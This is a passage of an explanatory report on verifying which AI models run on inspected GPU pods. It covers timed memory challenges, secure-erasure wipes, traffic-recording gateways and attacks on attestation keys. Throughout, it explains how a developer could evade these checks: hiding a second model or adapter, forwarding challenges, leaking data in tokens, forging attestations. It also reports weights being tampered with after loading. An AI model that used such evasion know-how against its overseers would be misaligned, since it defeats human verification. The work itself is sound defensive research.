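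| Where the data is | 50 GB | 1 GB | 50 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 3's own HBM | 10 ms | 0.2 ms | 0.01 ms |
| A neighbouring GPU, over NVLink | 111 ms | 2.2 ms | 0.11 ms |
| The host's memory, over PCIe | 781 ms | 15.6 ms | 0.78 ms |

For a full read, the differences look large enough to measure from another city. But they are based on the assumptions that the developer keeps the whole share elsewhere and that chip 3 processes data as fast as it can read it.

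If the developer moves only part of the share, chip 3 can fetch that part while it reads the rest from its own memory. In 10 milliseconds, NVLink can deliver about 4.7 GB and PCIe about 0.7 GB. So even a verifier with a perfect clock would not detect a developer who kept 9% of the share on a neighbouring GPU.

The speed of the hash matters more. Extrapolating from Gan and Ghodsi's measurements on a workstation GPU, hashing 50 GB would take just over half a second. NVLink could deliver the whole share in less than a quarter of that time. If chip 3 hashed the data as it arrived, a copy on the neighbouring GPU would cause no delay, while a copy on the host would still add about 0.2 seconds. An H200 is faster than the workstation GPU, but it would have to hash about five times as fast before fetching the share over NVLink took longer than hashing it.

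The verifier therefore needs a question that takes little arithmetic per byte. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note whose author warns that it probably contains major errors, suggests a dot product. The verifier sends a short random string. The prover expands it to the length of the stored data, multiplies the two bit by bit and adds up the results. The answer is a single bit, so a cheat would guess it correctly half the time, but would guess 20 in a row only about once in a million attempts.

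In the note's version, the prover expands the string with SHA-256, which takes about as much work as hashing the memory. The inspector would need a faster way to expand it. A dot product is also easy to divide among chips. If seven other GPUs each held part of the share, each could add up its part and send back a single bit instead of gigabytes of weights. A calculation in which each step depends on the one before is harder to divide, but GPUs get their speed from doing thousands of steps at once. A good challenge has to keep the chip's memory fully busy without letting other chips share the work, and these aims conflict.

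### Network delay and small samples

The inspector can subtract a constant network delay, so the problem is variation in the delay. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's report on experiments by the firm Amodo Design, assumes a round trip of 1 millisecond and calls this a safe overestimate for a modern data centre. If the delay varied by 1 millisecond, the inspector could not reliably use a 50 MB challenge to distinguish chip 3's memory from either of the other two locations.

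The gap grows by about 2 milliseconds for each extra gigabyte sampled if the data is on a neighbouring GPU, and by 15 milliseconds if it is on the host. To get a gap of 5 milliseconds, the inspector would need to read about 2.5 GB to detect a copy on a neighbouring GPU, or a third of a gigabyte to detect one on the host. Averaging repeated tests also helps if the variation is random, but it may not be, because the developer runs the network inside the building. If the inspector bases the deadline on trial runs there, the developer has a reason to answer slowly in the trials.

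The inspector could also make each read depend on the result of the one before, so that the chip cannot request all the data at once. Reading from local memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, and fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. A chain of 100,000 reads would take about 10 milliseconds locally and 100 to 200 milliseconds with the data on another server, even though it reads only a few megabytes. *PoSME* (2026) uses this technique, called pointer chasing, to prove that a computer has worked through a large block of memory. It fills the block with data computed from a seed, so it would need changes to test a model's weights.

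Cankaya's working paper on treaty verification defines a "response-time domain" as a set of places whose delays differ by less than the timer can resolve. A correct and timely answer shows that the data is somewhere in the domain, but not where. For a distant inspector using small samples, all the GPU memory in the building may be one domain.

Moving the timer closer makes the domains smaller. Cankaya calculates that a timer at a server's network connection could distinguish that server's memory from another's. With well-tuned software, the network card's timing varies by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, well below the 1 to 2 microseconds a trip to another server takes. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated this with a timing probe at any point in the network. Even if it works, the eight GPUs in the pod may still form one domain because NVLink connects them closely.

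### When another chip does the work

All these calculations assume that chip 3 has to fetch the data, but the developer would do better to send the key to a chip that already holds the data and have that chip compute the answer. Each GPU in the pod has 91 GB free, enough for a second 50 GB share. If chip 4 holds a copy of chip 3's share, it can read the copy at full speed and return a short answer, which delays the reply only by the time the messages take. Chip 3 would then be free to run something else. A developer with many pods serving the same model would not need an extra copy, because chip 3 in another pod would already hold the same bytes.

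The inspector can make this harder by challenging all eight chips at once. Chip 4 would then have to read 100 GB, which takes 21 milliseconds instead of 10. The developer's best response would be to spread chip 3's share over the other seven chips. Each would read about 57 GB and finish in 11.9 milliseconds, only 1.5 milliseconds later than an honest pod. Whether the inspector could notice that delay depends on how steady the network is and whether the challenge allows several chips to divide the work.

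### Monfared and colleagues' test

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built and measured a memory challenge that doesn't rely on keys in the GPU. They consider several levels of trust, including one in which the owner may have altered both the host and the GPU's firmware.

The test first places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. After a random wait, the verifier sends a set of nonces. The GPU runs many copies of a hash function called Argon2id, mixing the stored data into each one, and combines the results into one short answer. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took, then picks a new random wait.

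Argon2id is a memory-hard function, meaning that computing it quickly requires a large amount of memory. Some of the memory addresses it reads depend on earlier results, so the data is difficult to fetch in advance. In the experiments, each copy made one pass over 1 MiB of working memory.

In the main experiment, Monfared and colleagues ran 550 tests on an H100 with 60 GB of random data, comparing the times when the data was in the GPU's own memory and when it was in the host's. The times differed by more than 350 milliseconds, and the two groups were easy to tell apart. The difference was still visible when they ran the test remotely and when the program accessed the data before the timed run.

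The paper estimates the gap as the size of the data divided by the PCIe bandwidth. At 64 GB per second, the gap for 60 GB would be about 940 milliseconds. If the real gap was much closer to 350 milliseconds, the GPU may have hashed some data while it fetched the rest, or it may not have read the whole block. An inspector would need to know which, because any part of the block that the program never reads could be missing.

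Monfared and colleagues also ran language models on the H100 during the tests. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit in the GPU's memory alongside the random data, so part of the data moved to the host and the answers became visibly slower. To pass, an owner would have had to keep the random data on the GPU and accept a slower model.

The waits between challenges varied uniformly from zero to two minutes, and over ten-minute runs the test had almost no effect on power use or on the speed of the language models. The main drawback was that the random data took up memory. The random timing also doesn't rule out short breaches. An owner who moved the data out right after a challenge and put it back 12 seconds later would face only a 10% chance of a challenge in between. How much this matters depends on how often the verifier issues challenges.

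The paper also describes three tests for whether a GPU is busy. The verifier gives the GPU hash puzzles, long chains of squarings, or large matrix multiplications, and checks for delays caused by other work. On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, running a language model at the same time slowed the hash puzzles, and a larger model slowed them more. These tests use far more power than the memory challenge and cannot identify which model caused the delay.

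For the inspector, the most important gap in the evidence is that Monfared and colleagues timed the slow case only with the data in the host's memory. They did not test a neighbouring GPU, which is a faster hiding place and can compute the answer itself. They also did not measure how often the test would wrongly flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one, and they left the choice of deadline for each type of hardware to future work. The clear separation of times in the laboratory is encouraging, but a treaty partner would want to know the false alarm rate before accusing anyone.

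### A signature for the GPU model

To stop owners from forwarding the challenge to different hardware, Monfared and colleagues add a numerical signature. GPUs round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The test runs a fixed series of matrix calculations, collects the rounding errors and hashes them into a short value. The GPU then uses this value to scramble the random data before answering, so a different type of GPU should produce a wrong answer.

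The signature identifies a type of GPU, such as the H100, but not an individual one. Monfared and colleagues accept this because they allow an owner to pass the work to an identical GPU. The inspector, however, needs to know which GPU did the work, and the signature can't distinguish one H200 in the pod from the other seven.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that separate A100 cards from two cloud companies gave bit-identical results when the software and settings matched, even though only one was a PCIe version. Rounding depends on the chip's design and the software, so small manufacturing differences between cards do not change the results.

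The same study gives a reason to doubt that the signature proves the hardware type. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors (CPUs) that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100 and the H100. For one type of layer in Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program matched every intermediate value on all four. In a test of the more complicated attention layers, it matched all 71 million values. A cheat may not need such a program, because if the calculation and its input are fixed, the signature is the same every time and anyone with brief access to the right GPU can copy it. The verifier would have to choose a fresh input for each challenge and set a deadline too short for a CPU to imitate the GPU.

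Software updates can change the signature too. Cankaya found differences of 1% to 5% in a model's internal values between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, but none between 12.8 and 12.9. An honest developer could fail the test after a routine update unless the inspector knew which version the pod was running.

### From random data to weights

A test with random data shows that a GPU has set aside some memory for it. To show that the approved model is there, the inspector would have to use the weights as the test data. The weights are already in memory, so the developer loses no space to the test. The program could read them in a fixed order while the model stayed in use.

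Checking the answers becomes harder once the experts' secret list runs out, because the inspector has no copy of the weights. One solution is to record evidence first and evaluate it later, as in the wider system that Cankaya proposes. The inspector could time and save the reply, and a guarded computer inside the developer's building could later recompute the answer from the weights.

Weights are also partly predictable, unlike random data, so the developer may be able to store less than the full 50 GB and rebuild the rest on demand. When a verifier generates test data from a seed, it can control how long rebuilding takes. In Amodo's tests, a dishonest machine could compute about 40,900 hashes in the 1 millisecond allowed, so samdorey chose data that would take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild. Nobody can regenerate a trained model from a short seed in a fraction of a second, but the verifier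 cannot control how far the model's weights compress.

By a rough calculation, if the weights follow a bell curve, lossless compression could save about a third of the space they take up in BF16, a common 16-bit format. BF16 gives each weight 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent (roughly, its size) and 7 for its remaining digits. Because most weights on a bell curve have similar sizes, the exponent would carry only about 2.5 bits of information. In an 8-bit format with a 4-bit exponent, the saving falls to about 19%, or about 9 GB per chip in the inspector's pod.

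The developer would have to decompress the weights within the deadline. This is difficult if the challenge keeps the memory fully busy, but easier if a slow hash leaves spare time. Scrambling the weights with a key, as Monfared and colleagues do with their random data, would not prevent this, because the program could decompress each piece and scramble it just before hashing. In any case, 9 GB adds little to the 91 GB already free on each chip.

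A closely related model is a more serious problem. Suppose the developer retrains the approved model and 1% of the weights change. Chip 3 could hold the new version and a list of the old values. The list would take up about 1 GB, half for the values and half for their positions. To answer a challenge, the program would read the new weights, put back the old values as it went, and hash the result. It would read 51 GB instead of 50, which would take an extra 0.2 milliseconds. The answer would be correct and almost certainly on time, even though the pod was serving a model that no expert had tested.

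Passing the challenge therefore shows that the hardware can produce the approved bytes very quickly. To conclude that the approved model is in use, the inspector would also have to rule out such a list by accounting for the remaining memory or checking the model's outputs.

### Testing the program instead of the data

An earlier project, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023), used timing to check the program on the GPU. Its goal was to run trusted code on NVIDIA's A100, which lacks the confidential mode of later chips. If the method worked in the pod, the inspector could start an approved program on chip 3 and have it hash the weights, without relying on a secret key inside the GPU.

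SAGE adapts a method developed for ordinary processors and used in systems such as Pioneer, which ran on the Pentium 4. The verifier sends a random challenge, and a program on the GPU computes a checksum of its own code, reading it in an unpredictable order. The program uses the whole GPU and leaves no idle time, so an attacker who alters it either gets the checksum wrong or answers late, because hiding the change takes extra instructions. If the answer is correct and on time, the verifier and the GPU establish a secret key and use it to protect the code and data they exchange.

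Ivanov and colleagues timed a checksum loop that ran 100,000 times. Normal runs took 0.4941 seconds on average. They set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which would wrongly reject about 0.5% of honest runs. Adding one do-nothing instruction to the loop raised the minimum time to 0.4966 seconds, so the test can detect even that small a change. The margin is only 0.2 milliseconds, however, so the timer has to be very close to the GPU. SAGE's verifier runs on the same machine, in a protected area of an Intel processor called an SGX enclave.

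The test that achieved this sensitivity left out SAGE's defence against an attacker who runs an altered program while computing the checksum from a clean copy elsewhere in memory. The version with that defence rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs. It used only 75% of the GPU's peak performance, which leaves room for an attacker's instructions. Ivanov and colleagues managed to use the spare capacity, but the GPU then took 12.4 seconds and the verifier needed between 8 and 39 minutes to check the result, which they considered impractical. They think NVIDIA could solve the problem with its knowledge of the hardware.

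SAGE also assumes a weaker opponent than the inspector faces. It guards against a remote attacker who has taken over the machine's software, and it trusts the GPU's firmware, the Intel enclave and the owner's description of the hardware. In the pod, the enclave would be in a server that the developer owns and can open. SAGE's verifier checks the GPUs in a machine from the most powerful to the least and keeps control of each one, to stop one GPU from answering for another.

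Later work focuses more on the data than on the program. Monfared and colleagues cite SAGE, but they dropped the enclave and accepted a less precise test that works over a network. Cankaya also describes MULTIPASS, a scheme that forces any extra data out of a chip's small internal memory and times the result from a microcontroller on a dedicated link. Most schemes on Cankaya's list need a timer close to the memory. An older one for detecting malicious software on phones worked best with the timer on the SIM card, because network delays varied too much.

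Cankaya expects that fitting a pod with one timing probe for each group of GPUs connected by NVLink would cost far less than the GPUs. Each probe would need challenges that the developer cannot predict and a secure way to report to the inspector. Researchers would also have to measure how quickly different kinds of memory respond from different points in a real data centre, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

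## Could another model be hidden beside the declared one?

Even if all eight fingerprints match, the pod's 728 GB of spare HBM could hold a second 400 GB model and leave 328 GB for the cache. The developer's claim that nothing else is loaded therefore needs separate evidence.

The inspector can't require the spare memory to be empty, because the pod needs it for a cache to serve anyone. At the earlier figure of 6.7 GB per text, 728 GB would hold 108 conversations at once, or 48 with a second model loaded. An inspector who doesn't know how many customers the pod serves can't tell that anything is wrong. The two models would have to share the chips' time, but much of that time is idle at quiet hours.

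The hidden model could be kept in host memory or on disk and loaded into HBM only when needed. The eight chips together could copy it from host memory in about 0.8 seconds. According to samdorey, the fastest current SSDs read up to 14 GB per second, so a single drive could supply the 400 GB in about half a minute. To rule out a second model, an inspector must also account for the host's memory and disks.

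If the inspector trusts the chips, software can do much of the work of detecting a hidden model. In a design by Baker and colleagues, the hardware starts only approved system software, which requires the developer to declare each workload as training or inference and to state which memory locations hold the weights and data. But a compromised chip could send data without logging it, and a compromised CPU could give an uncompromised AI chip instructions that never appear in the log.

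### Filling the memory

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips can fill their memory with random data instead. If a chip with 141 GB of memory can return any part of 141 GB of random data on demand, it has no room for anything else. Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure, because the random data overwrites whatever the memory held before.

The method was developed to remove malware from cheap connected devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces it to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, and the device returns a keyed hash of all of it. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device has to store everything else before it can start hashing.

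That protocol fails if the device can pass the data to a helper. Early designs therefore assumed that the device was isolated, for example inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced this with a weaker assumption, that any helper takes longer to reach than the device itself. Their protocols have three phases:

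1. The device fills its memory with data that the verifier has specified.
2. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time, and times each answer.
3. The verifier accepts the proof only if every answer is correct and on time.

Each extra question makes it less likely that missing data goes unnoticed. A hidden 400 GB model would take up 35% of the pod's HBM, so an inspector who asked ten questions would miss it only about once in 80 attempts. Smaller amounts of missing data take more questions to detect. To rule out 1 GB of missing data with 95% confidence, the inspector would need about 3,400 questions, which would take 3.4 seconds at 1 millisecond each.

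Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers and found them practical, although slow devices took several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting. A verifier can use 71 questions to check that a device with 8 KB of memory has erased at least 90% of it, with at most a 1-in-1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. These results are encouraging for small devices, but the largest one tested had 440 KB of memory, and the pod's HBM is more than two million times that size.

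In the timed test for the approved weights, chip 4 could answer for chip 3 from a copy in its own free memory. Filling every chip's memory with different random data also prevents this, because chip 4 then has no room for the copy. This works only if the inspector fills the GPUs, the host's memory and the disks at the same time. Otherwise, as samdorey points out, the developer could move the hidden data from one device to another ahead of the wipe.

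Another pod could still help the one being tested. Cankaya suggests ruling this out by measuring response times or physically disconnecting the machine. If the pod has to stop serving customers during the test anyway, unplugging its network cables seems simpler.

### Sending the data or computing it

The inspector can send the random data over the network or have the pod compute it. A network link of 400 gigabits per second could fill the pod's HBM in about 23 seconds. Truly random data can't be compressed or worked out from other data, so the pod has to store all of it. Bursuc and colleagues proved that a protocol of this kind is secure without assuming anything about hash functions.

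Sending data takes much longer once disks are included. A full rack of GB200s, a newer NVIDIA system, has about 500 TB of memory and storage. samdorey estimates that one link would need two to three hours to fill it. Amodo Design therefore chose Bursuc and colleagues' other approach, in which the verifier sends a short seed and the machine computes the data itself.

This creates a new way to cheat. The developer could delete some of the data and recompute it when the inspector asks. To prevent this, the protocol arranges the values in a graph, where each value depends on earlier ones:

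L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here L(n) is the value at point n of the graph, and p₁ to pₖ are the points that lead into it. Anyone who has the values at p₁ to pₖ can recompute L(n) with a single hash. The design therefore keeps only values that are far apart in the graph and discards the ones in between, so rebuilding a missing value requires first recomputing a long series of discarded ones.

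Let q be the number of hashes a cheat can compute before the deadline, and γ the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing value. The proof is secure if

q < γ

In Amodo's tests, q was 40,900 for a deadline of 1 millisecond, and γ was 65,536, the next power of two, as the graph's design requires. At the measured speed, rebuilding a value would take 1.6 milliseconds, so the answer would arrive too late.

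The margin is small. A developer whose code ran 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's could delete data and still meet the deadline. Doubling γ would widen the margin and add only about 13% to the work per stored value, which grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of γ.

A server also contains both CPUs and GPUs, and a cheating operator could use the faster processor to help the slower one. Amodo reduced this risk by using a different hash function for each. The data in host memory comes from a function based on AES encryption, for which CPUs have special instructions, and the data in HBM comes from BLAKE3, which suits GPUs.

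### Amodo Design's experiments

Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. It erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory, and all of an attached SSD. The hard part was deciding which memory to leave alone. When the erasing program overwrote the wrong part, the operating system either crashed or shut the program down to reclaim memory.

The engineers then measured hashing speeds on a server with H200s, the same type of GPU as in the inspector's pod. Filling 130 GiB of memory (about 140 GB) from a single graph would have taken the CPU 61 hours. The machine computes about 2,000 values for each one it keeps, so storing 4.4 billion values would have required 9.1 trillion hashes. Splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph, reduced the work per value and let the processors fill many chunks at once.

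Scaling up from these measurements, samdorey estimates that a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in a rack, would need 43 minutes to fill its HBM and host memory. This figure comes from a corrected version of the report. The first version gave wrong times because its calculation partly ignored the rule that only values that are hard to rebuild count. The corrected figure is still a projection, so a treaty partner would want to see somebody wipe a complete tray.

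Disks take far longer to fill. Amodo's 1 TB SSD had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB, once its fast cache was full. Filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB per second. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might be faster, and Amodo plans to test this.

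| What the machine fills | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 130 GiB from a single graph | 61 hours | Calculated from the measured CPU speed |
| One 1 TB SSD | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| HBM and host memory of a GB200 tray | 43 minutes | Projected |
| 15 TB of SSDs in a GB200 system | About 24 hours | Projected |

The developer could avoid the long wait by keeping all SSDs outside the pod and loading models over a link the inspector can monitor. HBM and host memory would then be the only large stores left to wipe. Amodo lists separating storage from compute trays as a question for future work.

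### What a wipe leaves behind

Some memory always goes unerased, because the machine has to hold an operating system, drivers and the erasing program itself. Amodo thinks a minimal version of Linux could keep this below 1 GiB, but has not yet worked out how small the GPU drivers can be. Network switches also have their own memory, and SSDs contain spare storage that the host can't normally address.

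A gigabyte of unerased memory can't hold a second 400 GB model, but it may hold an adapter. In the earlier example, the adapter had about 0.2% as many weights as the matrix it modified. If the developer adapted every matrix in the approved model in the same proportion, the adapter would take up about 0.8 GB at one byte per weight. A developer who hid it in the unerased memory could wipe everything else, reload the approved model and then use the adapter to change how the model behaves. The inspector would have to examine the unerased memory or reduce it to well below a gigabyte.

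The wipe also removes the approved model, so the pod has to load it again before going back to work. If the inspector watches the reload, the inspector knows what the pod contains at that moment. After that, anything new has to come in from outside or be computed inside. How long the inspector can rely on the result depends on how quickly either could happen. More frequent wipes take up more of the pod's time. Wiping a GB200 tray once a day would take up about 3% of its time, not counting the reload.

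### Keeping the spare memory full

The inspector could keep the pod's spare memory full while the pod is working, instead of emptying the pod now and then. One proposal is to fill the space with registered weights and test regularly that they are still there. This is meant to stop the developer from training a model, which takes much more memory than running one.

A common training setup needs about 16 bytes for each weight. The weight and its gradient (the direction in which training will adjust it) take 2 bytes each, and a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages take 4 bytes each. Training all 400 billion weights this way would need 6.4 TB, more than five times the pod's HBM. The 728 GB of spare memory is enough to train about 45 billion weights, before counting the working data for the training texts. If registered weights filled 600 GB of it, the remaining 128 GB would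 be enough to train about 8 billion.

This would make it hard to train a large model from scratch in the pod. It would do much less to stop the developer from retraining the approved model, whose weights are already loaded. Training an adapter takes 16 bytes per weight only for the adapter's own weights, so an adapter with 800 million weights needs about 13 GB. The working data also takes up space, but the developer can reduce it by training on short texts or by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them.

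Filling the memory would also cut the number of conversations an honest developer's pod could serve at once from 108 to 19, assuming 6.7 GB per conversation. The developer would have good reason to object, but an inspector who freed more memory for the cache would also free room for training.

Random data is the safest filler. Weights from other registered models compress to some extent, and a second copy of the approved weights would be useless because the program could answer every question about it from the first copy. Whatever the filler is, the inspector has to test host memory too, since the developer could otherwise move part of the training data or the filler there between tests.

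### Recording everything that enters or leaves

A hidden model is of little use to the developer if nothing it produces can leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a gateway on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. They assume that guards and inspections keep the developer from adding other connections. The gateway handles traffic as follows:

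1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could use for a secret message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the inspector only the hashes.
3. The developer stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which recomputes the declared work and checks that it produces the same output.

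If the developer sent out an answer from a hidden model, the gateway would have recorded the answer's hash, and the declared model would not reproduce the answer. The inspector needs to check only a small random sample, as with proofs of inference.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. When one side's device sends data, a glass splitter copies the light in the fibre so the other side can see exactly what was sent. When the gateway needs random numbers for packet headers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Between rival states, this is an advantage over attestation, because no single company's secret key can undermine the whole system.

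The hashes could expose customers' conversations if each covered too little text. A language model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If every hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and read the replies. Cankaya and colleagues recommend covering at least ten tokens per hash, or grouping many packets.

The gateway doesn't prevent hidden work inside the cluster, and some information can still get out. The largest leak is through the answers. Rounding differences make them hard to recompute exactly, so a developer could encode about 0.1 bits in each token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days.

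In the inspector's pod, the same leak would be 1,600 bits per second. At that rate, sending out a 400 GB model would take about 63 years. But a token of text needs only about 17 bits even without compression, so a hidden model could send out more than 90 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a conversation. Recomputing answers exactly, as Cankaya has done for a small model, could eliminate most of this leak.

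The other leaks are smaller. A developer could stage hardware failures and encode a message in the points where answers break off, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about a kilobit per day from the whole 200,000-GPU cluster. Radio signals and power lines could bypass the gateway. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

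Incoming traffic is harder to control. The gateway hashes it, but customers can send any text or image, so the developer could hide instructions or even weights in ordinary-looking requests. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They assume that each outgoing token takes about 200 bytes including its packaging, or 3.2 MB per second for the pod. If hidden data came in at that rate, a 0.8 GB adapter would arrive in about four minutes and a 400 GB model in 35 hours. A daily wipe would therefore interrupt the delivery of a whole model, but not of an adapter.

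Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That estimate is plausible because similar equipment already records traffic for stock exchanges. However, nobody has tested the full design against a determined attacker.

Other researchers want to restrict traffic as well as record it. Training across many servers normally requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while a server that only answers prompts mostly exchanges text. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a working demonstration of bandwidth limits between servers. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that a data centre's work divides into small, separate pieces, which is true of answering prompts but not of large-scale training.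 Both methods aim to rule out large training runs, so a second model that only answers prompts could run under either.

### Chips that nobody declared

All these methods start from a list of chips. Even if the inspector wipes the pod, keeps its memory full and records its traffic, the developer can still run a second model on unlisted chips in another building. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared hardware out of their design.

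A small number of hidden chips could be enough to train a model if the declared chips do most of the computing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how this could happen in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary use of a model. A developer could run them on the 95% of its chips that are under inspection and calculate the weight changes on the other 5%. For a declared cluster of 100,000 chips, that would take about 5,300 hidden ones.

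The developer would then have to load the new weights onto the declared chips so that the next attempts come from the improved model. Replacing the approved weights would change their fingerprint, but the developer could avoid this by hiding an adapter in incoming traffic and storing it in the spare memory. Wipes and traffic checks could make this slower and riskier, but they would not prevent the developer from using the approved model's recorded answers to train a different model entirely on the hidden chips. To find those chips, a verifier would need other evidence, such as the records Shavit proposed for tracking chips from factory to owner.

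## What happens if the hardware or its keys cannot be trusted?

The signature on an attestation shows only that somebody used a particular secret key. The inspector has to make five assumptions about the hardware to conclude that the approved weights are on chip 3. The developer owns the building, so it might be able to make most of those assumptions false.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false | Claims that lose their support |
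|---|---|---|
| The secret key has stayed secret | Anyone with the key can sign any fingerprint, with a fresh nonce | Identity, place and time |
| The firmware is honest | A genuine chip signs a false or outdated measurement | Identity and time |
| The maker is honest | The maker certifies a key that belongs to no chip, or signs dishonest firmware | Identity, place and time |
| Nobody has tampered with the board | Added parts change the data after the hash, or expose the key | Time, and also identity and place if the key leaks |
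| The chip is where the developer says | A chip in another building answers | Place |

The last column omits completeness and use because a signature does not establish them even when the hardware and its keys can be trusted. An approved program, such as one that logs every request, might give an inspector evidence about them, but that evidence would also become worthless if someone could forge the report that identifies the program.

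The most important key in the pod is the CPU's attestation key. NVIDIA's report does not cover the weights, so the model's fingerprint reaches the inspector in the CPU's quote. Someone who had this key could sign a quote containing the approved fingerprint, whatever the pod held, and send it with eight genuine GPU reports.

Trusting the GPU firmware mostly means trusting NVIDIA, which has to sign it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. To run firmware that produces false reports, the developer would need to exploit a flaw in these protections or get NVIDIA's help.

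Outsiders would struggle to rule out either one. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to checking NVIDIA's security claims. A dishonest maker could keep a copy of each chip's key, so it would not need a hidden flaw. The chip may also be counterfeit, a possibility that Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, includes among the threats to AI systems. A counterfeit with no certified key would fail the inspector's check unless a genuine chip elsewhere responded in its place.

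### Attacks on server processors

In 2025, several groups of researchers with physical access to servers defeated the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of Intel and AMD. TEE.fail, the attack that worked on the newest processors, came mainly from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. It takes three minutes and also requires control of the core of the operating system, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The developer already has both kinds of access because it owns the server and runs the operating system.

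The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that had trusted, fully up-to-date status. These keys let them run AI workloads without any TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. An inspector would find that every signature was valid and that the fingerprint matched the registry. Intel can revoke a key once it learns of a leak, but a developer who extracts a key from its own server has no reason to report it.

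This kind of cheating takes more work if the inspector accepts quotes only from a list of declared processors, because the developer then has to extract a key from each one. If the inspector accepted a quote from any genuine Intel processor, one stolen key would be enough for every pod the developer owned.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said this about two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, and did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that an extra memory protection on its newer processors helps against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the later TEE.fail attack also reaches those processors, but leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also offers no mitigation,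 because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope.

NVIDIA promises somewhat more protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential mode should withstand, and exclude only "sophisticated" ones and denial of service. But the GPU relies on the CPU's TEE to protect the host's memory, and Intel and AMD don't promise that their TEEs will withstand even basic physical attacks. A cheap attack on the CPU can therefore defeat the GPU's attestation without anyone touching the GPU.

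The makers' position is hard to reconcile with how they sell these products. Customers use a TEE to keep the cloud provider from seeing their computations, and a cloud provider always has physical access to its own servers. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected. A cloud customer can follow that advice by choosing a provider with good locks and guards, but an inspector suspects the very party that guards the server.

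Researchers reported that someone with physical access might be able to run their own code on the AMD Security Processor, which produces AMD's attestation reports. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes this attack as outside the threat model, but AMD still released fixes in December 2025. An inspector could refuse reports from servers with the older firmware.

Guarding the server does not stop every attack. In 2026, researchers presented Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious host forge attestation reports on AMD's server processors without physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time. Fabricked would not affect the inspector's pod, which has an Intel host, but a developer with AMD servers could have forged reports without opening the servers.

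### Changing a model after it has loaded

On 29 October 2026, the hardware security company Eclypsium published a demonstration, carried out with NVIDIA, of a different danger. A component with enough control over the server can change the weights in memory after the usual checks have finished. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning of an "integrity gap" between the model that was loaded and the one producing the answers. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the host's software is the easiest target.

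Eclypsium demonstrated attacks on NVIDIA's platform that alter AI models. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that such attacks take less than a minute and that users notice nothing. Eclypsium's results indicate that other hardware is open to the same attacks. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protections block them.

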